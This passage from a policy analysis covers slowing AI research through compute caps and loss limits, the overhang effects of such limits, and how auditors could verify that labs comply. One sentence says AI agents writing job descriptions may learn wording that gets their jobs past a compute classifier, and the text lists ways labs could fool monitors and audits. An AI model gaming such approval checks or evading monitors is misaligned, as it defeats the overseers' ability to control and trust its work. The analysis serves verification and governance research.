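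| Yearly gain in efficiency | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 10^26 | 2.9 × 10^25 | 8.2 × 10^24 |
| 6 times | 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |

A limit of 10^26 operations per run would therefore allow steadily stronger models. After two years of sixfold annual gains, the largest permitted run would be worth 36 of today's. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says that a threshold of 10^26 left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for regulating large developers. That tenfold reduction would offset about 15 months of progress at the faster rate, or 22 months at the slower one. To hold capability constant, regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, and they would need a good measure of efficiency to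 know by how much.

The disclosure does less to weaken the case for a cap on a lab's total research compute. Epoch AI's median estimate of Anthropic's chips at the end of 2025 implies that the company could perform 10^26 operations in about 35 hours, or 0.4% of a year, if the chips ran at a third of their rated speed. A 20% cap would leave ample compute for a run of that size, but it would restrict the earlier experiments and agents that a lab uses to find efficiency gains. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so fewer operations per model don't mean that research needs little compute.

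If research compute produces these gains, a cap should slow them too. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* presents a model of this effect, in which halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of AI's time horizon. Time horizon is the length of task AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. The paper compared AI models of different sizes in two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found a similar relationship between training compute and time horizon in both. This supports the link between training compute and ability, but it doesn't test whether less research compute would lead to fewer new methods.

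Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no additional chips or human researchers, which Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* calls a software intelligence explosion. In Tadepalli's model, this requires AI to become able to do more research tasks and to become more efficient at the tasks it can already do. Neither improvement can replace the other. An explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations, and uncertainty about the rate of efficiency gains accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the result. Even a firmly enforced fixed cap might therefore only delay an explosion, though it could still make one slower.

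Some of the gains come from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined training methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better models and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency grew about 1.9-fold a year, well below the other estimates. Patel and Han studied only pretraining and used at most 10^19 operations per run, so they may have missed methods that help mainly at large scale. Their result still suggests that a cap should cover generating and filtering data, as Dean and Larsen's does. Otherwise, a lab could move compute from training experiments to data work, which produced most of these gains.

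A loss limit doesn't become weaker as pretraining gets more efficient, but it doesn't restrict reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress that would allow, using 19 reasoning models with publicly available weights from January 2025 to July 2026. He adjusted their loss for differences in tokens. At the same loss, scores on Epoch AI's index rose 6.9 points a year with newer models. The best scores among such models rose 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the progress (95% interval 35–75%) came without any improvement in loss.

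On these figures, a loss limit could slow the pace by at most about half. The result held whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web text or other material, so the choice of code alone is less likely to explain it. But he isn't sure that it applies to the leading labs' private models. Under a limit, labs might put more effort into reinforcement learning and make faster progress there, or run out of gains from existing pretrained models.

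### What builds up during a slowdown

Almost every proposal for slowing AI creates an overhang, as Larsen and colleagues note, but what builds up depends on the limit:

| Limit | What builds up | What the lab can do when the limit ends |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | Chips assigned to customers or safety work | Move the chips back to research |
| Loss limit | Better pretraining methods that no large run has used | Combine them in one large run |
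| Waiting period | Newer models that may not yet do research | Put them to work at once |

The chips suddenly speed up research, but they don't replace the experiments the lab missed. If the 20% cap ended after a year, the example lab could more than triple its research compute. By the AI Futures Project's estimate, research would then go about 2.3 times as fast as just before. Because that is roughly the pace the lab would have had without the cap, much of the delay should remain. The lab might still catch up somewhat because it would have easier discoveries left to make.

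A loss limit could lead to a much sharper jump if labs kept improving their pretraining methods, because they would have done much of the research already and would need only a new training run to benefit from it. A short waiting period creates a smaller overhang, because the overhang is only the difference between the newest model and the one the lab may use.

Larsen and colleagues modelled how capabilities would develop under all three approaches. They treated the loss limit as a cap on general capabilities, which creates somewhat more overhang than Pachocki's proposal because his would let reinforcement learning continue. Their separate estimates of the delay from a compute cap and from a waiting period cover only the time gained while the limit applies, so suddenly ending either limit could change the result.

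AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* sets out two possibilities for a lab that pauses and then resumes. It might continue at its old rate, so that every later milestone arrives late, or it might catch up with where it would have been. AI Impacts expects something in between. If a model the size of GPT-4 would have been much worse than GPT-4 had someone trained it in 2018, then the intervening years of research mattered as well as compute, and a lab that stopped its research couldn't catch up just by using more chips.

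If a lab can quickly recover the progress it missed during a slowdown, the slowdown is less useful for safety, but a lab that slows alone doesn't permanently give up its lead. If the lab can't catch up quickly, the slowdown gains more time but may let a rival get ahead. Someone arguing against slowing alone therefore can't assume both that the lab will lose its lead for good and that catching up will cancel the whole delay.

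Suppose a slowdown postpones the start of a dangerous period by T months. That period would normally last S months, but the overhang makes progress during it r times as fast. The time still gained by the end is:

time gained = T − S × (1 − 1/r)

The table applies this to four simplified cases, with times in months:

| Case | T | S | r | Time gained by the end | Length of the dangerous period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
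| A lab runs at half speed for a year, then resumes its old pace | 6 | 12 | 1 | 6 | 12 |
| The same lab then runs at double speed | 6 | 12 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| A one-year delay, during which the lab's chips triple | 12 | 12 | 2.2 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| A three-year pause in software progress, during which compute grows 100-fold | 36 | 12 | 25 | 24.5 | 0.5 |

The jump cancels the delay only in the second case. In the third, a lab with three times as many chips goes through the dangerous period about 2.2 times as fast, by the AI Futures Project's estimate, but the danger still ends 5.5 months later than it otherwise would have. Under this formula, faster progress can't shorten the dangerous period by more than its original length, so a delay longer than that always gains some time overall.

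But pausing software progress while compute keeps growing can give the world years to prepare and still leave people almost no time to respond once an intelligence explosion begins. Plan A proposes that the United States and China start such a pause in about 2030. According to Forethought's criticism of the plan, if the deal collapsed in 2033, an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year could take about two weeks. By 2040, after another hundredfold increase in compute, it could take less than a day.

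Larsen and colleagues conclude that an overhang makes a slowdown harmful only if the faster progress later does more damage than the extra time prevents. The extra time helps most if people use it to improve security, develop ways to monitor AI or negotiate a lasting agreement. It helps less if safety researchers can learn what they need only from the more capable models that appear during the dangerous period. A limit would be hard to lift in stages if it ended because one lab had broken it and the others were rushing to catch up.

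## Could a lab that cheated be caught?

Any shared limit on research depends on a good chance of catching a lab that secretly breaks it. Suppose a lab with the equivalent of one million H100 chips has promised to use no more than 20% of its compute for capabilities research. It reports 20% every two weeks but uses more.

An auditor who could see the lab's job records, electricity bills and chip purchases would probably catch a large violation that went on for months, but would probably miss a few dozen small experiments. The auditor could also do little about research that somebody else did for the lab.

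### Where a lab could hide the research

Dean and Larsen identify seven attacks on their own scheme for logging compute. Five work between the chips and the database, making the log wrong or incomplete. The other two, using external compute and misclassifying capabilities research, can each distort the published figure even if every database entry is accurate.

An auditor would have to look for each kind of cheating in a different place:

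| Problem | Example | Does anyone have to lie? |
|---|---|---|
| False entries | The lab logs a training job as customer traffic, or records busy chips as idle | Yes |
| Misclassified work | A team describes a study of training methods as safety research | Not necessarily |
| Undeclared compute inside the company | The lab leaves a data centre out of its records | Yes, if it says the records are complete |
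| Undeclared compute outside the company | A partner runs the experiments on its own chips | Not necessarily |

Dean and Larsen warn that a lab can misclassify work and use external compute without explicit deception, through what they call Goodharting. The name comes from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people are judged by it. Suppose a team wants to test a new way of scheduling a training run, and the lab's classifier counts the project towards the cap. The team rewrites the description to stress that the method makes training more predictable, which helps safety. The new description is true, and the classifier no longer counts the project. If agents write the descriptions, they may learn, without being asked, which wording gets their jobs approved.

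*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* warns that ambiguous rules for counting compute create loopholes. For example, if the rules don't cover the compute a supplier uses to generate training data, the lab and the supplier could both leave it out of their totals.

Somebody has to deceive the auditor to make false entries, but it may not be the chief executive. Dean and Larsen also worry about conspiracies within a lab that are hidden from its leaders. A pretraining team that is behind schedule might borrow chips from the safety budget and mislabel the jobs.

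### What a 6% error would allow

In the basic scheme, a third-party auditor checks each disclosure. Dean and Larsen argue that further measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant pressure to cheat. This is the conclusion of an argument, not the result of a test on a lab that was trying to cheat. Their summary also gives the figure without a denominator, which makes a large difference for a lab that reports 20%:

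| If the 6% is a share of | The lab could really be using | Excess over its report |
|---|---|---|
| All the lab's compute | 26% | 30% |
| The compute it reports as non-capabilities or idle | 24.8% | 24% |
| The compute it reports as capabilities research | 21.2% | 6% |

The figure is most naturally read as a share of all compute, because every other figure in the disclosure is too. Under that reading, the lab could use 260,000 chips for capabilities research while reporting 200,000.

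That would be a serious breach, but most of the slowdown would remain. The AI Futures Project estimates that a cut from 66% to 26% would still slow research by about 48%, compared with 57% for an honest cut to 20%.

The same error matters much more under a tighter cap. To hold the example lab at 200,000 research chips, the cap would have to fall to 6.7% of all compute after one year and 2.2% after two. If an audit missed 6% of all compute, the lab could use 1.9 times its allowance after one year and 3.7 times after two. An audit that is accurate enough at the start of a slowdown may therefore be far too inaccurate later, when the AI systems are more dangerous.

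Six per cent of the fleet is also 60,000 chips, far more than a lab would need to break a waiting period.

### Adding up chips, power and traffic

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, drew on existing research and 18 expert interviews to work out how states could check each other's large AI projects. Their working paper describes six layers of verification, each of which could confirm compliance on its own if states built it fully:

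- security features inside the AI chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical signals such as power use, combined with checks on the declared work
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies need little new technology. The other three layers need much more, and Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around them until researchers solve many problems.

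In the simplest technical check, an auditor lists the chips that a lab has bought or leased, subtracts those it has sold or scrapped, and compares the result with the chips in its data centres. This is easier because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025).

Hiding 60,000 H100-equivalents would mean hiding about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. That much computing capacity would need about 65 megawatts of power at the average efficiency of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. A company could hardly buy and run that many chips without invoices, a power contract and many technicians.

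In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) favour tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. Inspectors could start immediately by counting the chips at each site and installing cameras to check that none are removed. They would need access to the sites but no new technology. This method works less well for chips that a lab bought years ago and moved before the counting began.

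Once the auditor knows how many chips there are, they must find out what the chips are doing. A power meter can expose some false entries in the lab's log of chip use. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips that each draw 700 watts when busy and 100 when idle, and the lab reports 7% of them as idle but uses them for research. The site would draw 4.2 megawatts more than the log implies, about 6% of the expected total. If the lab instead logged a training job as customer traffic, the chips would be busy either way, so the total might hardly change.

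More detailed measurements can help catch mislabelled jobs. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tested a way to check whether the current supplied to a chip matches the work its operator has declared. The method compares the current with a reference recording, one short window at a time. It flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained hidden training.

However, the check can fail without warning if the reference recording is corrupt. If a lab secretly ran some training while the auditor was making the recording, the monitor could learn to accept that training as normal. Monitoring many chips could also produce too many false alarms. If a monitor checked each of a million chips once a minute and wrongly flagged only one check in a million, it would raise 1,440 false alarms a day.

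An auditor could also use the readings that chips already produce. Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether these readings can reveal training without exposing the model or its data. The tests ran over five adversarial rounds, since developers may try to defeat the monitor. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) notes that current chips offer few readings an auditor can trust, and that a resourceful operator can modify the chip. It explores having the auditor give the chip calculations to do and measure its timing and memory. A chip busy with other work should respond differently from an idle one.

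Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could reliably identify a job from power readings if a state was determined to disguise it. They think it might be feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, which would give them correctly labelled examples to learn from. A resident evaluator could get such examples much more easily than a foreign inspector.

The auditor can compare the log with a third record, the lab's network traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a device on the link between a data centre and the outside world to record a hash and a time for everything that passes. The auditor could later pick a declared job and ask the lab for the matching traffic. If the lab had invented the job afterwards, it would have no traffic that matched the recorded hashes. The method is probably weaker against a lab that keeps its data, experiments and results inside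 one building, because very little of that work would cross the link.

### Re-running a sample of the work

An auditor can rerun part of a declared job to check that it happened. Yonadav Shavit proposed an early version of this idea in 2023. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights in their memory, and the developer would keep enough information about each training run to show where those weights came from. Inspectors would also track the chip supply so that nobody could build up a large untracked stock.

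The check would go roughly like this:

1. While a training job is running, the lab saves checkpoints and gives the auditor hashes of them, along with hashes of the code and data.
2. The auditor later picks a random stretch between two checkpoints.
3. The lab supplies the first checkpoint, the code and the data, and the auditor confirms that they match the hashes.
4. The auditor runs that stretch again and compares the result with the second checkpoint.
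5. After enough samples, the auditor adds up the chip-hours that the declared jobs needed and subtracts them from the chip-hours available.

Scher and Thiergart call the last step compute accounting, which aims to show that too few chip-hours remain unaccounted for the lab to have broken the limit. The lab has to hand over the hashes before the auditor picks a job to check, because otherwise it could find out which job was picked and then choose a convincing cover story.

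Random sampling makes this practical. If 6% of the lab's total compute is capabilities research disguised by false entries, that is 7.5% of the compute outside the declared capabilities budget. An auditor who drew 39 samples from outside that budget, in proportion to compute, would have a 95% chance of picking at least one false entry. For the same chance, the auditor would need 299 samples if disguised research were 1% of the compute outside the budget, and almost 3,000 if it were 0.1%.

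These numbers hold only if the auditor can recognise a false entry. Two honest runs of the same job often give slightly different results, because chips round their calculations and may add the same numbers in a different order. The auditor therefore has to allow some difference, and a lab could try to hide false entries within that margin. Engineers can remove the variation for one model's answers, but doing so for every kind of job at a lab would be a huge task and would probably slow its honest work too. Baker and colleagues also list an unsolved problem, which is that somebody could design code and data to fool a partial re-run.

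A lab could also hide research by overstating how much computing a declared job needed. Suppose it declares that a job occupied 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 7.2 million GPU-hours. A re-run confirms that the job was real. But if the lab could have finished it with 10% less computing, it had 720,000 GPU-hours to spare for other research. To rule this out, the auditor needs a good estimate of how efficiently the lab could have run the job, and making that estimate is also on the list of unsolved problems.

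Rival states would also have to agree on where to re-run the work, because the code and data are valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart call a data centre that every party trusts "a tall order". *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft by Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a system meant to work without chips that both sides trust. Network taps would collect the evidence, and the two sides would examine random samples of it in rooms with no connection to the outside. Cankaya published the draft to invite corrections from engineers and policy experts.

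Checking would be easier if a single lab let an auditor in. The work could stay on the lab's premises, and the auditor could sit beside the engineers who wrote the code. But re-running a job shows only what it computed, so the auditor couldn't tell from that whether the job was safety or capabilities research.

### Records that the chips sign

A chip could also produce evidence that its owner can't easily rewrite. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside the chip. When a job starts, the chip hashes the code and uses the key to sign a record of the hash. An auditor can check the signature without knowing the key. If the lab changes the record later, the signature no longer matches.

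Nvidia already sells chips with a version of this technology, called confidential computing, which keeps a job's code and data in a protected area and can certify which code is running there. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), a report based on an August 2024 workshop, discusses using such features to report how much compute and what data a lab used, without revealing the data. It also describes possible attacks and open research questions.

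The main difficulty is that the lab being checked owns the building where its hardware is kept. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Mahhouk and colleagues, 2025) reports that commercial systems protect against some passive physical attacks, but that their makers explicitly exclude active tampering, such as inserting a device between the processor and its memory. That gap may be acceptable to a customer who rents chips from a reputable cloud company, but it is much more serious when the owner has months alone with the hardware and a strong reason to cheat.

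Rezabek and colleagues also point out that existing certificates show what code is running, but not where. A chip could prove its rough location by answering signals from several servers around the world. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server within five milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres from it. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the chip's key could fake its location by having another machine answer in its place.

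They see more promise in adding a secure processor next to each AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared job. It would do this inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tries to open it. In November 2024, they estimated that one such device could probably go from design to testing in less than two years, and that owners could then fit it to chips they already had.

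Two years later, the technical tools for verification were still not ready to deploy, according to David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a survey whose writer says he is no expert. The individual checks had reached very different stages:

| Check | What it could expose | Stage by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and matching purchases | Chips missing from the declared total | Inspectors could start immediately if they had access |
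| Power meters for a whole site | Busy chips that the lab reports as idle | Meters exist, but converting power into chip-hours accurately is unsolved |
| Current supplied to each chip | Training in place of the declared work | Tested |
| Readings from the chips themselves | Training in place of the declared work | Tested, but operators may be able to alter the readings |
| Hashes of network traffic | Jobs that don't match the traffic | Proposed |
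| Re-running samples | Jobs that didn't happen as declared | Proposed for whole data centres |
| Signed records from chips | Code that differs from the declared code | On sale, but not secure against an owner who tampers with the chip |
| Secure processors beside the chips | Memory contents that don't match the declared job | Proposed |

David (in Somerville) concludes that if governments agreed to a full pause today, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites, but that better tools would let the data centres run again for permitted work.

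The tools also take time to build, and a slowdown may have to start before they are ready. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that some measures would take about a year to put in place, and that developers would need at least another year to find ways around them. The second estimate assumes AI isn't rapidly speeding up research. If it is, developers could get around the measures much sooner.

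Auditors can start before every tool is ready. Scher and Thiergart assume that the cheater is a state with great resources, but they note that physical access can often replace missing technology. A company has no intelligence service to help it deceive auditors, and its engineers can resign and talk. If a single lab lets auditors in, they might catch most large violations using purchase records, job logs, electricity bills and interviews, without any new hardware.

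Combining several imperfect checks also raises the chance of catching a violation. If three independent checks each had a 40% chance of catching it, the chance that at least one did would be 78%. In Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control, with the numbers used earlier, that is more than enough to deter an effort with a 30% chance of success, but not quite enough to deter one with a 40% chance. The checks may not be independent, however. Someone who controls both the job log and the power meter data could make them match.

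The auditor also has to be able to follow up on an alarm. A lab might refuse to explain a discrepancy by claiming that the explanation is a trade secret. Baker and colleagues suggest that a party's refusal to cooperate could count as a violation of the procedure, whether or not the party had broken the limit. Both sides would have to agree beforehand on what the auditor may ask to see after each kind of alarm.

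### Why small experiments are hard to find

A frontier training run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months. The chips constantly exchange data and draw a great deal of power, and the run produces large checkpoints. A small experiment may use eight chips for an afternoon, and from outside it can look like a safety test or a customer's job.

The length of a run matters as much as its size. If an auditor has a 5% chance of noticing a hidden job on any given day, they have a 95% chance of detecting a 60-day training run, but just under a 10% chance of detecting a two-day experiment. A lab that ran a hundred secret experiments would almost certainly have at least one discovered, but it could plausibly call a single unreported two-day job a mistake. That excuse would be much less convincing for a 60-day run.

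Most of the proposed systems aren't designed to find small jobs. Baker and colleagues' proposal covers only jobs that use thousands of chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller users. A lab that cheated could do a lot of research below that level. Two thousand chips running for two months provide 2.9 million GPU-hours, enough for 960 projects of the kind Owen and Bye tested.

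A lab could try to disguise a large training run by dividing it among many small sites. Scher and Thiergart mention that groups of about 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large run, and conclude that inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres. Some of the inspectors' best evidence would come from the connections between the sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* considers such an operation highly unlikely to stay secret. The lab could disguise the traffic, but inspecting one site might reveal its links to the others. If inspectors had an independent 10% chance of finding each of 20 sites, they would have an 88% chance of finding at least one.

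Inspectors could also make such a run impractical by limiting the connections between groups of chips. In Scher and Thiergart's example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but only a very slow link to everything else. Serving customers needs little outside bandwidth, because a million tokens of text take up about four megabytes. Training one model across many groups needs much more, because the groups have to share their updates to the model's weights. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, one full set of updates takes up two terabytes. Developers can compress this data or send it less often, so the limit would have to be well below what training would normally need.

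Such a limit only partly constrains reinforcement learning, because much of the work consists of a model attempting problems, and the attempts are text, which can be sent over a slow link. A lab could claim that a group of chips was answering customers when the chips were generating practice attempts for the next model. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes that checkers recompute the outputs to confirm that the declared work produced them. The goal is to reduce the room for hidden data to less than 0.01%.

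Limits on bandwidth do even less to prevent scattered research. Twenty sites that train one model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, but twenty sites that each test a different idea need to share only their results, which could be sent in an email. Discovering one site also might not lead inspectors to the rest.

### Research that never reaches the log

Even a perfect log of a lab's own chips wouldn't include work done elsewhere. Rented computing is the easiest to trace, because the lab has to pay for it. An auditor can ask for the bills and compare them with the provider's records. A lab could evade this check by renting through another company, or by spreading the work over several providers so that none of them sees much of it.

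Splitting or altering jobs to stay outside a rule is called compute structuring, by analogy with splitting bank deposits to avoid a reporting threshold. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, examined the forms it could take and judged that cloud providers could probably detect it. Such detection could help enforce rules on large training jobs. It would help less with a research cap if a lab ran a few ordinary-looking experiments with each of a dozen providers that didn't share their records.

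Partners are harder to deal with. A lab could invest in a start-up that studies training methods on its own chips, then buy the company or hire its staff. It could also give a university free access to its models and read the papers that result. These arrangements are common in the industry and most are harmless. The rules would have to state when a partner's compute counts as the lab's own, perhaps when the lab pays for the research, chooses the questions or gets the results before anyone else.

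Other companies' models create a similar gap. Lifland points out that a lab could use a rival's publicly available model for its own AI research. The rival would log the work as serving a customer, and the lab would log nothing because the work didn't use its own chips. Both logs could be accurate, yet neither would count the work as capabilities research. An auditor could close most of this gap by using the lab's spending on outside models to estimate the computing involved, and adding that to the lab's total.

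Ideas are the hardest to trace. A researcher who changes jobs can carry a useful training method in memory, without moving a file. RAND's framework for protecting algorithmic insights describes the ways of stealing them as broad and centred on people. A main defence is to let each employee learn only what the job requires. RAND adds that stronger protection has drawbacks for the organisation. It could also make verification harder, because fewer people would understand a whole project well enough to recognise a violation and report it.

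A lab that has honestly cut its research can still get ideas from outside, by hiring people and reading papers, without breaking the cap. Its models will then improve faster than you would expect from its research log, so the slowdown will be smaller than it appears.

An auditor might detect unlogged research by comparing the log with the lab's results. If a lab reports that it has cut its research compute by 70% but its models keep improving at the old pace for a year, it may have done research elsewhere, or it may have found very good methods. The auditor could ask where each change to the training recipe came from and look in the log for the experiments behind it. Most ideas fail, so the log should also contain failed experiments. If a lab's best new methods all worked on the first recorded attempt, the lab probably made earlier attempts elsewhere.
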